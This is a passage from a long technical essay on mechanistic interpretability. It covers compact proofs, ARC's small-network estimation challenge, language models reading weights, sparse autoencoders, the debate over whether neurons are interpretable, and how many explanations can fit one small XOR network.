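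Modular addition is one example of a group, a set of elements with a way of combining any two of them that can always be undone. The ways of shuffling five cards form another group, in which the order of combination matters. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), by Chughtai and colleagues, proposed that networks trained on any group generalise the clock. Each element a corresponds to a matrix ρ(a), chosen so that multiplying matrices mirrors combining elements. The network multiplies the matrices for a and b, and scores each candidate c by

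tr(ρ(a) ρ(b) ρ(c)⁻¹)

where tr, the trace, is the sum of the entries on a matrix's diagonal. At the right answer the product is the identity matrix, which has the largest possible trace for these matrices. For modular addition, ρ(a) is a rotation of the plane by the angle wa, and the trace is 2cos(w(a+b−c)), so the formula gives the clock back.

Stander and colleagues disagreed after studying networks trained on shuffles. They described circuits that work with cosets, which are sets of related elements, such as all the shuffles that move the top card to third place. Each team had evidence from weights and interventions that fitted its own account. A later paper by Wu and colleagues partly unified the two accounts, using structure that both teams had missed. It also changed the test, judging each explanation by what it could be used to prove about the network's accuracy. The new account gave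 strong guarantees for some of the trained networks and weak ones for others. The earlier accounts, used alone, gave no useful guarantee.

### Scoring an explanation by what it proves

Gross and colleagues (2024) had introduced this test under the name "compact proofs". An explanation should let us prove that a network reaches at least a certain accuracy, using much less computation than running the network on every input. The explanation is scored on how close the proven bound is to the network's true accuracy and on how much computation it takes to check the proof.

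The main example was max-of-k, in which a small transformer reads k numbers and outputs the largest. Testing every input gives the exact accuracy without requiring any understanding of the network, but the number of inputs grows exponentially with k. With 64 possible numbers and four positions, there are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, inputs. The network solves the task with an attention head that gives more weight to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. A proof can use this mechanism by checking how strongly the head prefers one number to another for each of only 4,096 ordered pairs, checking that copying a number raises that number's score, and combining the two results into a statement about all sequences.

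Gross and colleagues found that more faithful explanations led to tighter bounds, and that shorter proofs required more understanding of the mechanism. Their main difficulty was with what the explanation leaves out. Suppose an explanation predicts that the right answer leads by m, and that n small leftover terms each shift the lead by at most ε. A proof that knows nothing else about the leftovers must allow for the worst case, in which they all point the same way:

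guaranteed lead = m − nε

If m is 5, n is 100 and ε is 0.1, the guaranteed lead is −5, and the proof establishes nothing. If the leftovers had random signs, they would typically add up to only about 1, and the network would almost always be right. But that assumption is not allowed in a proof, so the bound can be poor even when the explanation describes the mechanism correctly. The problem grows with depth because later layers can magnify the leftovers of earlier ones.

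### A network with 432 parameters

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies the theory of AI alignment, replaces the proof with an estimate. Researchers deduce a "mechanistic estimate" of a network's accuracy from its weights, without running the network on examples. They can treat the parts they haven't explained as noise until they have a reason not to, so they don't have to assume the worst case, but the estimate comes with no guarantee.

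ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of networks on which to try this. They have between 8 and 1,408 parameters and belong to four families, one for each kind of algorithmic task. ARC has spent the longest on networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. They are recurrent networks, which read one number x at a time and update a short list of activations h:

h ← ReLU(W h + v x)

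ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. After the network processes the last number, a matrix U turns h into one score per position. With d neurons and n input numbers, the network has d² + d + nd parameters.

ARC judges an estimate in two ways. The first compares its squared error with that of random sampling using the same amount of computation. The second, surprise accounting, adds up, in bits, how surprising the checks in the explanation were and how surprising the network's accuracy still is given the explanation. A check that had an even chance of succeeding adds one bit. ARC considers the network fully understood if the total is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation that went into selecting it, which is roughly how many times one would have to halve the set of possible networks to reach one this good.

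The case with two neurons, two inputs and ten parameters shows what success looks like. The second-largest of two numbers is the smaller one, so the network only has to compare them. A person can write weights that do this perfectly:

v = (1, −1), W = [[−1, 1], [1, −1]], U = [[1, −1], [−1, 1]]

After the first number x₀, the two neurons hold its positive part and its negative part. After the second number x₁, they hold ReLU(x₁ − x₀) and ReLU(x₀ − x₁). The first neuron is above zero if x₀ was smaller, and the second if x₁ was smaller. For the inputs 3 and 1, the neurons end at 0 and 2, the scores are −2 and 2, and the network correctly picks the second position.

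The trained network has the same pattern of signs but slightly uneven weights. ARC showed that its decision depends on a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, with different positive values of a₀ and a₁ in six wedge-shaped regions of the plane. In four regions, the imbalance between a₀ and a₁ cannot cause an error. In the other two, a₀ and a₁ agree to about one part in 2¹¹, so the network errs only in a sliver next to the line x₀ = x₁. The predicted error rate is 1 in 2π × 2¹¹, or about 1 in 13,000, which is very close to the measured rate. Sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to estimate the rate as accurately. The checks contribute about 40 bits of surprise, more than half of them from the near-equality in those two regions. ARC considers it plausible that this equals the amount of optimisation that selected the network, though it did not measure that amount independently.

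The next network has four neurons, three inputs and 32 parameters, and is 98.5% accurate. Going through the regions one at a time already took too much work to count as an explanation, so ARC used approximate symmetries to treat several together. Its estimate roughly matches sampling, and ARC believes it "more-or-less" fully understands the network.

This approach stops working for a network with 16 neurons, ten inputs and 432 parameters, because the number of regions grows exponentially with sequence length. ARC instead looked for features, a more familiar interpretability method. After rescaling, neuron 2 approximately holds the largest number before the newest one, or zero if all the earlier numbers are negative. Neuron 4 holds the amount by which the newest number exceeds that value. Three more neurons hold related quantities, such as the maximum with one particular position left out.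 A person can extend this idea to build a 22-neuron network by hand that is 99% accurate, compared with 95.3% for the trained network.

Nonetheless, ARC does not count the trained network as explained. Most of the other 11 neurons have dense connections and do not correspond to neurons in the hand-built version. The descriptions of the five neurons are approximate, and nobody has worked out how the approximation errors combine. Since the release, readers have described more of the neurons, largely by fitting formulas to observed activations. These descriptions are progress, but the challenge requires an estimate deduced from the weights.

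The standard may seem unfair because sampling is so effective. Running the network on 10,000 random sequences would normally give its accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points, and a laptop can do this almost instantly. A person might understand an algorithm without being able to calculate its error rate with less computation than that. ARC partly concedes the point, since it treats matching sampling as a practical target and reserves "full understanding" for surprise accounting. The standard does expose an explanation that accounts for the network's successes but not for the 4.7% of cases in which it fails.

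*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (May 2026) reported a mechanistic method that beats sampling. The method tracks cumulants, which are statistical summaries of the activations, from layer to layer. However, the networks have random weights, so they contain no learned algorithm to find. The paper conjectures that a mechanistic estimate can match any other method for any network, if one also knows how training selected the weights. If so, one could estimate how often one chess program beats another without having them play. For small trained networks, the target remained open that summer. Hilton (2026) still described it as "surprisingly difficult to achieve" in the abstract of *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, a talk on 31 August.

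In *Returning to ARC*, ARC's executive director separates two hopes behind the programme. The first is that every regularity in a computation has a good explanation, which the director considers very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the network was, which the director gives less than even odds. The 432-parameter network bears mostly on the second hope, because training found it easily, while several researchers have put a great deal of work into explaining it without success.

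### Language models that read weights

Much of this work is slow because people do it by hand. In 2026 researchers began giving the weights to language models. Takehi and colleagues at MIT printed the weights of small networks as text and asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra about them. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026), a replication study, lists the original results. Without tools or a list of candidates, Astra named the game that each of four small networks played: Breakout, Pong, Pac-Man and Freeway. It also named the shapes that three image-generating networks drew. But it failed all four times it had to pick out a sycophantic language model, one trained to flatter its users, from the weights alone. Once it had a tool for inspecting attention, it succeeded on all three pairs it attempted.

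Astra can also write networks. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) reports that it wrote 20,486 weights in a single reply, producing a network that scored 517 at a version of Breakout. A network of the same design scored 25 after 500 million steps of ordinary training. Writing a network differs from reverse-engineering one because the writer can choose an algorithm that is easy to express in weights, as ARC did with its hand-built networks, while a reader has to work with whatever training produced. Reading also seems to get harder quickly as networks grow. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) reports that Liu and Yang found Astra, without tools, to be reliable on networks of 353 weights and less so at 3,457.

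A correct answer may also come from something other than the weights. From its input and output sizes alone, a network that takes 32 × 32 colour images and has ten outputs looks like one trained on CIFAR-10, a common set of photographs of animals and vehicles. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, tested this possibility in November with a different model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. He trained image classifiers of about 125,000 parameters on five datasets and gave Claude the weights as text, with no tools and no names.

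Claude recognised the CIFAR-10 networks with about 90% confidence. As evidence, it found a pattern of signs in the last layer that separates four of the outputs from the other six, matching the split between vehicles and animals. Ahmed then renumbered the outputs without retraining the networks, moving the vehicles to positions 2, 4, 5 and 7. Claude found the split at its new location but still assigned names in CIFAR-10's usual order, so all nine of its interpretations of class pairs were wrong. For example, it described the outputs for automobile, ship and truck as four-legged animals. When Ahmed scrambled the weights within each array, Claude's confidence fell to 45%, but CIFAR-10 remained its best guess.

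Claude made a similar mistake with a network that classified satellite photographs with 99.57% accuracy, concluding that the network had learned to recognise animals. Claude correctly linked a feature for dark green to output 4, but called that output "frog". The feature responds most to trees, and output 4 is the class for trees.

Ahmed concludes that Claude combines accurate local arithmetic with memories of famous datasets. For example, Claude used running averages stored in one network to work out that training had stopped after about three updates. Ahmed found no sign that Claude traced a computation through the middle layers, but he ran most conditions only once and did not ask it to calculate the output for a specific input, which would have tested tracing directly. Following 125,000 weights without a calculator may also be too hard for any reader.

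*Computation, not weight access* (2026) therefore distinguishes having a network's weights from being able to compute with them, and gives its language models a calculator. It also describes Weight Oracles, which are language models trained to diagnose small transformers from their weights, with ordinary code doing part of the calculation. Ahmed notes that they reach up to 99% accuracy in simulating small transformers. The benchmark in *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* (2026) lets models write and run their own programs to analyze the weights. A language model with such tools is in much the same position as a human researcher, and its explanations need the same tests.

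### Why size is a poor guide

The modular addition network has about 500 times as many parameters as ARC's unexplained one, but the symmetry of its task was probably what most helped Nanda and colleagues explain it. Adding 1 to a and subtracting 1 from b leaves the answer unchanged, and no number has a special role. Mathematicians have long known that sines and cosines are the natural coordinates for problems with this symmetry, which gave the researchers good coordinates to try. In those coordinates, a matrix of thousands of numbers reduced to ten directions. The task of locating the second-largest input has symmetries too, since reordering the inputs moves the answer with them. But a recurrent network processes its inputs in sequence and treats early and late ones differently, so its weights need not reflect that symmetry.

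It also helps to have a candidate algorithm. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) extended the analysis of modular addition to other modular operations, and found exact analysis harder because not all of them have such a known algorithm. But knowing how to solve the task is not enough. Any programmer can write code to find the second-largest number in a list, and ARC built a network that does so with 99% accuracy, but neither algorithm matched what most of the neurons were doing in the network trained on this task.

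Part of the contrast comes from the measure of success. Nanda and colleagues tested whether the network still worked after they replaced its parts with formulas, while ARC asks whether anyone can deduce how often the network fails. Modular addition has only 12,769 possible inputs, so a computer can check them all and there is little reason to estimate the accuracy. The second-largest task takes arbitrary real numbers, so checking every input is impossible. The five neurons that ARC described might count as a respectable partial circuit by the standards of much published work. ARC acknowledges that an algorithm could do well on its measure by producing excellent estimates from the weights in a form that no person can follow. It therefore calls its approach "ambitious" and "mechanistic", but perhaps not "interpretability".

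## Which parts a network should be divided into

ARC's partial account of its 432-parameter network describes five neurons one at a time, which assumes that a neuron is a sensible unit to describe. Early reasons to doubt this came from language models. Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models into Understandable Components* describes a neuron in a small model that was active on academic citations, English dialogue, Korean text and HTTP requests. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic, and we can infer little about what the model is doing from its activity.

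The usual explanation for polysemanticity, where one neuron responds to several features, has been superposition. This is the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving them directions that overlap slightly. A feature here is a property of the input, or of the model's own state, that the network represents. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes polysemanticity, which researchers observe, from superposition, which is one possible cause. Polysemanticity can also arise when features are at right angles to each other but don't line up with the neurons. Suppose two neurons represent one feature by the activations (1, 1) and a second by (1, −1). Both neurons respond to both features, yet the features don't overlap, and a later layer can read each of them perfectly.

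### Many directions in few dimensions

In superposition, each feature has its own direction, and the activations are the sum of the directions of whatever features are present. A later layer reads a feature by taking the dot product of the activations with its direction. Two dimensions have room for only two directions at right angles, but three directions fit if they are 120 degrees apart:

v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), v₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

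The dot product of any two is −0.5. If a ReLU then sets negative readings to zero, the results are:

| Features present | Activations | Reading of 1 | Reading of 2 | Reading of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A feature that occurs alone comes through perfectly, two that occur together each come through at half strength, and all three cancel out. The scheme therefore depends on features being sparse, meaning that each is usually absent. If each occurs on 1% of inputs, independently of the others, an input with the first feature has about a 2% chance of containing another.

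Larger spaces have far more room. Two random directions in d dimensions have a dot product of roughly 1/√d in size, so in 4,096 dimensions they are typically within a degree of a right angle. A standard probability argument shows that there are at least about

N = exp(dε²/4)

directions whose dot products with one another all lie between −ε and ε. For d = 4,096 and ε = 0.1, that is about 28,000 directions. For ε = 0.15, which still keeps them at least 81 degrees apart, it is about ten billion.

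The drawback is that features interfere with one another. When k other features are active at strength 1 in a space of d dimensions, their small overlaps add noise of about √(k/d) to every reading. With 100 active features in 4,096 dimensions, the noise is about 0.16, against a signal of 1. Noise this small rarely causes an error in reading a single feature, but errors add up across many. Of 28,000 inactive features, about 19 would read above 0.5 by chance.

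### Sparse autoencoders

If superposition is the cause of polysemantic neurons, researchers should look for directions, without knowing in advance how many there are. For this they train sparse autoencoders, or SAEs. An SAE converts a list of activations x into a longer list f, most of whose entries should be zero, and then rebuilds x:

f = ReLU(W_e x + b_e)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

Each column of W_d is an entry in the SAE's dictionary, a direction of length one, and f gives the strength of each entry. Training minimises

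L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty that grows with the total strength of the entries in f, which favors using few of them. A larger λ makes f sparser and the reconstruction worse. After training, researchers read the texts on which an entry is strongly active and name it.

Neither term in the loss depends on what the network does with x. Suppose a vision network represents "red" and "circle" as perpendicular directions, and a red circle activates both at strength 1. Describing it with two entries incurs a penalty of 2λ. A single "red circle" entry, pointing halfway between them, would have a strength of √2 and a penalty of about 1.41λ. Both descriptions reconstruct x perfectly, so if the dictionary has room, using the combined entry gives a lower loss, even though the network may handle colour and shape separately.

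The penalty also distorts the strengths. If a single entry has the right direction and a true strength of a, the SAE's value f minimizes the loss (a − f)² + λf at f = a − λ/2, which is too low by λ/2. Some later designs avoid this by fixing the number of active entries instead. Anthropic's researchers acknowledged in 2024 that an SAE's loss is an imperfect guide to how useful its features are, and advised others to keep inspecting the features.

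### What a dictionary leaves out

One can check a dictionary by replacing x with x̂ while the model runs. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimated that with the best SAEs of the time, doing this at a single layer usually left a model predicting no better than one trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the compute. Studying a circuit of SAE features requires SAEs at several layers, which may degrade the model further.

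Papers often reported this damage in a way that made it look small. Leo Gao, replying to Bushnaq, criticised measuring how much loss an SAE "recovers" compared with setting the activations to zero. Suppose a model has a loss of 2.0, the SAE raises it to 2.5, and zeroing the activations raises it to 10. The SAE then recovers 7.5 of a possible 8, or 94%. The damage looks much larger when converted to training compute. Text is partly unpredictable, so no model can get below a certain loss. Suppose this floor is 1.7, and the loss above it shrinks in proportion to compute to the power −0.15, roughly the rate in DeepMind's 2022 "Chinchilla" study. A model with a loss of 2.5 would then need about 1/700 of the compute needed for a loss of 2.0. Such conversions are rough, and Neel Nanda replied that the right curve for a given model is hard to find.

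A dictionary's contents also depend on its size. Leask and colleagues (2025) moved entries from larger SAEs into smaller ones. Some of these entries added information that the smaller dictionary had missed, while others were more specific versions of entries it already had. To test whether the larger dictionaries' entries were indivisible, they trained another SAE on a dictionary's directions. It split an entry for Einstein, for example, into scientist, Germany and famous person. Because small dictionaries are incomplete and the entries of large ones may be compounds, there may be no size at which an SAE finds the network's true parts.

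In the most practical test, Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried in 2025 to detect harmful intent in users' requests. Linear probes on the raw activations did better than probes restricted to a few SAE features, especially on kinds of prompts missing from the training data. The team then gave SAE research a lower priority. Later that year, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, it adopted this kind of empirical feedback as its general measure of progress.

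This comparison is somewhat unfair to SAEs, because a probe needs labelled examples of a property that someone has already thought of. An SAE needs no labels and produces a list of candidates, some of which a researcher might not have thought to look for. Nanda guessed in the exchange with Bushnaq that SAEs could be useful despite their poor reconstructions. An SAE can be a source of hypotheses without finding true parts, provided that someone then tests the hypotheses on the original network. The test is necessary because SAEs find plausible features even in networks with random weights, so a plausible feature is weak evidence by itself.

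### Dividing the weights, and features that curve

An SAE divides a network's activations. Parameter decomposition, which Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues introduced in 2025, divides its weights. In a simple version it writes a matrix as a sum of pieces,

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …

where each piece reads the input along its vᵢ and writes the result along its uᵢ. Training looks for pieces that add up to the original weights, while needing as few as possible of them on any one input. If the method says an input does not need a certain piece, researchers can delete that piece and check that the output stays the same.

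Some methods start from the weights because patterns in the activations may come from the data and have little to do with the computation. Two circuits may also use the same activations differently, one as a particular animal and the other as a set of attributes such as "large" and "furry". A single dictionary may capture only one of these, but the weights contain whatever both circuits use. However, there are many ways to write any matrix as a sum, so the parts still depend on how the method defines "sparse" and "simple".

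SAEs and parameter decomposition mostly look for straight directions, which suit properties that are either present or absent. Other properties vary continuously or are cyclic. The modular addition network placed numbers on circles, and Engels and colleagues found in 2024 that language models do the same with days of the week and months. Neighbouring points on such a curve are nearly parallel, with a dot product of 0.98 for two points ten degrees apart on a circle, whereas superposition relies on dot products close to zero. Anthropic's researchers suspected in 2024 that networks embed these curves in more complicated ways, which would make neighbouring values easier to tell apart. An SAE can cover a circle with 12 entries or with 40, each active on a short arc, and neither number is more correct.

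### The case for going back to neurons

All of this work on alternatives assumed that neurons had failed as units. In October 2026, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, by Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, argued that they mostly hadn't failed. Cammarata had earlier helped find some of the examples that convinced the field that superposition occurs.

The most famous polysemantic neuron, in the image classifier InceptionV1, responded to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape they share, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary of MIT Technology Review's interview with him. In the circuit that introduced superposition, a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons, to be recovered by later layers. Cammarata now says that no later neuron uses that combination, and that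 he knows of no other published circuit with the right structure.

Cammarata's retrained networks are better evidence because they test superposition. If networks mix unrelated features when they run out of neurons, smaller networks should mix more. Cammarata trained improved versions of InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes and reports that the smaller ones had coarser neurons, not more mixed ones. For example, a small network might have one neuron for all cars where a large one had neurons for particular kinds. Almost none of the original network's last-layer neurons were easy to interpret. After changing the architecture but keeping the same model size and training data, he counts 99–100% of last-layer neurons as easy to interpret.

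Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron acquires related meanings as it develops. One neuron detected the letters "iy", then "diy", then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages would call the neuron polysemantic.

These results may not extend to all vision networks. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that single neurons in AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, gave less complete and less understandable explanations than principal components, the perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most. AlexNet may have the same kind of architectural problems that Cammarata blames in InceptionV1, but the comparison doesn't test this.

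Earlier studies of language models found very few interpretable neurons. Cammarata recalls that in Anthropic's 2023 study of a one-layer model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 on an interpretability rubric, and that his own project at OpenAI that year counted about 1.7% of neurons as interpretable. He now estimates, from preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job and another 7% have two related jobs, while researchers don't yet understand the remaining 2–4%.

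A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation. In many current models, a neuron takes two readings of the residual stream h and multiplies them:

a = SiLU(g · h) × (u · h)

SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero, so the first factor works as a gate. The second factor can be positive or negative. The neuron adds a·w to the stream, where w is a fixed vector, so it can push the stream along w or against it. Cammarata counts these two poles separately because they can have different jobs. A neuron with two unrelated jobs, one on each pole, would count as two clean poles.

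The 90% figure also depends on how broadly one defines a neuron's job. A neuron for Donald Trump also responds weakly to MAGA hats and people associated with him, and a neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and steam engines. Cammarata warns that the percentage is only a rough indication. In smaller samples that he examined more closely, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures when he considered only strong activations.

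### What the measurements show

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) published Goodfire's first detailed measurements in November, in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer's MLP consists of many small networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. Goodfire's 2.9% rise in loss comes from setting the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero on every forward pass.

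By Bushnaq's measure, the 2.9% rise in loss is larger than it sounds. If the original loss is 2.0 and the floor is 1.7, the pruned model would match one trained with about a third of the compute. If the floor is 1.5, it would match one trained with about half. This is still far better than his estimate for inserting one SAE, even though pruning altered neurons throughout the model. But the two tests measure different things, because an SAE has to rebuild the activations from its dictionary, while pruning leaves the strongest activations unchanged. The 2.9% figure therefore shows that a few neurons account for most of the model's performance on each token, but it doesn't measure whether anyone can describe what those neurons do.

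It also leaves open how many neurons "few" amounts to. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), a blogger called inneratom-ai fixed the permitted rise in loss at 2.9% and measured how many neurons 23 open models had to keep on each token. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. The total number of neurons grew much faster than the share fell, so the number needed on each token went up in all four families of ordinary, or dense, models:

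| Family | Sizes compared | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

Goodfire's 92.2% also excludes the shared expert in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which is always on and which Tigges and colleagues didn't prune. When inneratom-ai included the shared expert's neurons, the pruned model kept about 18% of its active neurons, not 7.8%. Ranking the neurons of the shared and routed experts together reduced that share to 12% for the same loss.

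The router may also make neurons look more selective. In two other mixture-of-experts models, expert neurons looked unusually selective on the tokens the router sent them, but they looked almost as selective when the blogger inneratom-ai sorted the tokens with a standard clustering method instead. Much of the selectivity therefore came from the sorting. inneratom-ai hasn't run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token it is.

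To learn what each neuron does, Tigges and colleagues also traced which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output, and grouped the results into "modes", or distinct roles. Most neurons had only one mode, or one that mattered far more than the others. AI agents then experimented on each neuron and wrote a description of it. Given this description, a judge model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

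Random passages are an easy test of a neuron's description. Few of them concern Colorado, so for a neuron that responds to Colorado, "places in the American West" might score nearly as well as a precise description. Passages about Utah or Wyoming would be a harder test. The score can also hide rare behaviour. Tigges and colleagues mention a Colorado neuron with a rare second mode for tornadoes. Suppose tornadoes account for one in twenty of the passages that activate it, and the test contains equal numbers of activating and random passages. A description that omits tornadoes could still be 97.5% accurate, even when the tornado mode is the one an investigator most needs to find.

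Simulation is a stricter test because it requires a value for each token. The researchers removed a neuron, put back activations that a model had predicted from the neuron's description, and measured how much of the damage this repaired. For strong activations, it repaired 73% of the repairable damage. If 80% of the damage was repairable, for example, that would be 58% of the total. The percentage depends heavily on what counts as 100%, as it does for the "recovered loss" of SAEs.

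In a third test, agents used the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of ten billion tokens. This is good evidence that the descriptions identify something that activates the neurons, but the test can't show what else might activate them.

Tigges and colleagues say that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. They claim only that a neuron's important activations serve a small set of functions that a short description can capture. Their results come from one model, and as testingthewaters points out, nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the methods would work on models whose architectures are secret.

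### Reading what a neuron writes

A neuron may respond to unrelated inputs and still have a single effect. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct activates for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when it activates omits the shared name, but the neuron promotes the token "John" in both cases. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, use this example to argue that researchers should look at what neurons contribute as well as what activates them.

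A neuron's contribution is always a multiple of its vector w, so the task is to find out what w means to the rest of the model. An older method, the logit lens, multiplies a vector from a middle layer directly by the unembedding matrix W_U, as if the remaining layers weren't there. This works near the end of a model but often fails earlier, because those layers still have to change the representation. Shone and Dunlap instead use the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). For a layer ℓ, it estimates the average effect of all the later layers:

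J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

The derivative is a matrix, called a Jacobian. It gives the change in each number of the final residual stream, at position t′, per small change in each number of the stream at layer ℓ and position t. Gurnee and colleagues averaged it over a thousand prompts, over positions t, and over t and every later position t′. Leaving out a rescaling step, the scores for a vector w are then

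scores = W_U J_ℓ w

with one score per vocabulary token. The highest-scoring tokens are those that w makes the model more likely to produce, now or later in the text, on average.

With this tool, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Neurons' outputs kept roughly the same meaning when moved to most other layers. Facts were more spread out, and the researchers usually had to change many neurons to make a model get one wrong, but those neurons generally represented related concepts.

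The 1% figure holds only for what the J-lens can show, and the lens works with single tokens. Gurnee and colleagues note that many important concepts take several tokens to express, that readings from roughly the first third of a model are mostly noise, and that most of the features a model represents lie outside the set the lens picks out. The lens could therefore miss some neurons' second contributions. If a neuron's vector promotes "John" and also changes where a later attention head attends, the list of tokens may show only "John".

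Averaging over contexts can hide a vector's effect. If a vector raises a token's score in half of all contexts and lowers it equally in the other half, its average effect is zero, although it changes the score in every context. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report in *Circuits Updates* that some positions also contribute very noisy derivatives, which spoil the average. Their J++ lens groups similar activations, fits a separate Jacobian to each group and largely discards the groups that give poor readings. It was better than the original lens at finding the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning.

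*Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) examines when an average of derivatives is close to the best linear prediction of the output. A result called Stein's identity implies that the two agree exactly if the activations follow a bell curve. For example, the derivative of x³ is 3x². If x follows a standard bell curve, the average derivative is 3, and the best-fitting line through the origin also has a slope of 3. But if x is always 1 or −1, then x³ equals x, so the best line has a slope of 1, while the average derivative is still 3. Sparse features, which are usually zero and occasionally large, are far from a bell curve.

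### Clean neurons and a crowded residual stream

Even if neurons mostly represent one feature each, superposition may occur elsewhere in the network. GPT-3 has about 4.7 million MLP neurons, and all of them write to a residual stream with 12,288 dimensions. At most 12,288 directions in that space can be perpendicular to one another, so the neurons' output vectors have to overlap.

Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, takes roughly this view. She expects this kind of compression in the stream, where it is needed much more, but not in the neurons, because superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. She also cites a parameter decomposition by Goodfire that found fewer active components in MLPs than there are neurons. If superposition had packed several computations into each neuron, we would expect more components than neurons.

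A neuron-based account does not cover attention heads, which read directly from the residual stream and have no MLP neurons. Explaining which positions a head attends to still requires dividing the stream somehow, so SAEs and other methods of finding directions remain useful even if Cammarata is right about MLPs.

### Describing the parts and understanding the whole

Several researchers objected to Cammarata's essay soon after it appeared. According to the same news summary, Chris Potts of Stanford University said that it was little more than a hunch and did not make the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of ARC wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. Neel Nanda found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the big picture.

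The November papers answer part of Potts's objection because they contain measurements that other people can repeat. Already, inneratom-ai has repeated one and plans to test the 90% figure next. The papers don't answer Hilton's objection, because one can describe nearly every part of a network and still not know how it works. His 0.01% figure can't be a measurement, though, since there is no agreed scale for understanding.

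The modular addition network shows how this can happen. Someone could accurately describe most of its 512 neurons as responding periodically to the two inputs. This description would predict the neurons' activations well but leave out the algorithm, which depends on how the output matrices combine the neurons.

A large model has many more parts to combine. The largest Gemma 3 model needs 286,000 neurons for one token, which form about 41 billion pairs, and a different token may need different neurons. Most pairs probably don't matter. inneratom-ai credits the research organisation Transluce with showing in 2025 that circuits built from neurons can be small and faithful to the model, but each circuit explains only one behaviour.

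Neurons can be useful even when we don't know how they work together. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by what activates them and what they write. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. DeepMind's probes had similarly beaten SAE features. Steering models with the neurons worked about as well as trained methods, and an auditor used them to help find hidden behaviour. Cammarata himself lists as an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

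## When several explanations fit the same network

Researchers who agree on how to divide a network into parts can still disagree about how those parts produce a behaviour, and several accounts may pass all the usual tests. Statisticians call this problem non-identifiability. A parameter is identifiable if unlimited data would leave only one possible value for it. If y = (a + b)x, for example, no amount of data on x and y can determine a and b separately, because a = 1 and b = 4 fit as well as a = 2 and b = 3. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* applies the idea to explanations. An explanation is identifiable if no incompatible explanation meets the same standards, which is the uniqueness condition for a well-posed question.

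### Every explanation of a tiny network

The researchers trained an MLP to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, so it was small enough for a computer to go through every candidate circuit. They tried two strategies.

The circuit-first strategy starts by deleting some neurons and connections and running what is left as a network of its own. If this smaller network still gets every answer right, the next step is to try to interpret each of its neurons as a logic gate. A neuron can often be interpreted as more than one gate. Suppose its activation is 0 when neither input is on, 0.5 when one is on and 1 when both are. The neuron computes OR if any activation above 0.25 counts as "on", and AND if the threshold is 0.75. Either interpretation is acceptable if the later neurons can be given gates that fit. The search found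 85 perfect circuits with a total of 45,543 interpretations, an average of about 536 each.

In the algorithm-first strategy, the researchers began with a formula for XOR, such as "A or B, but not both", and looked for groups of neurons that held its intermediate values. They tested only two formulas by hand. Both fitted perfectly, and there were 159 ways of placing them in the network.

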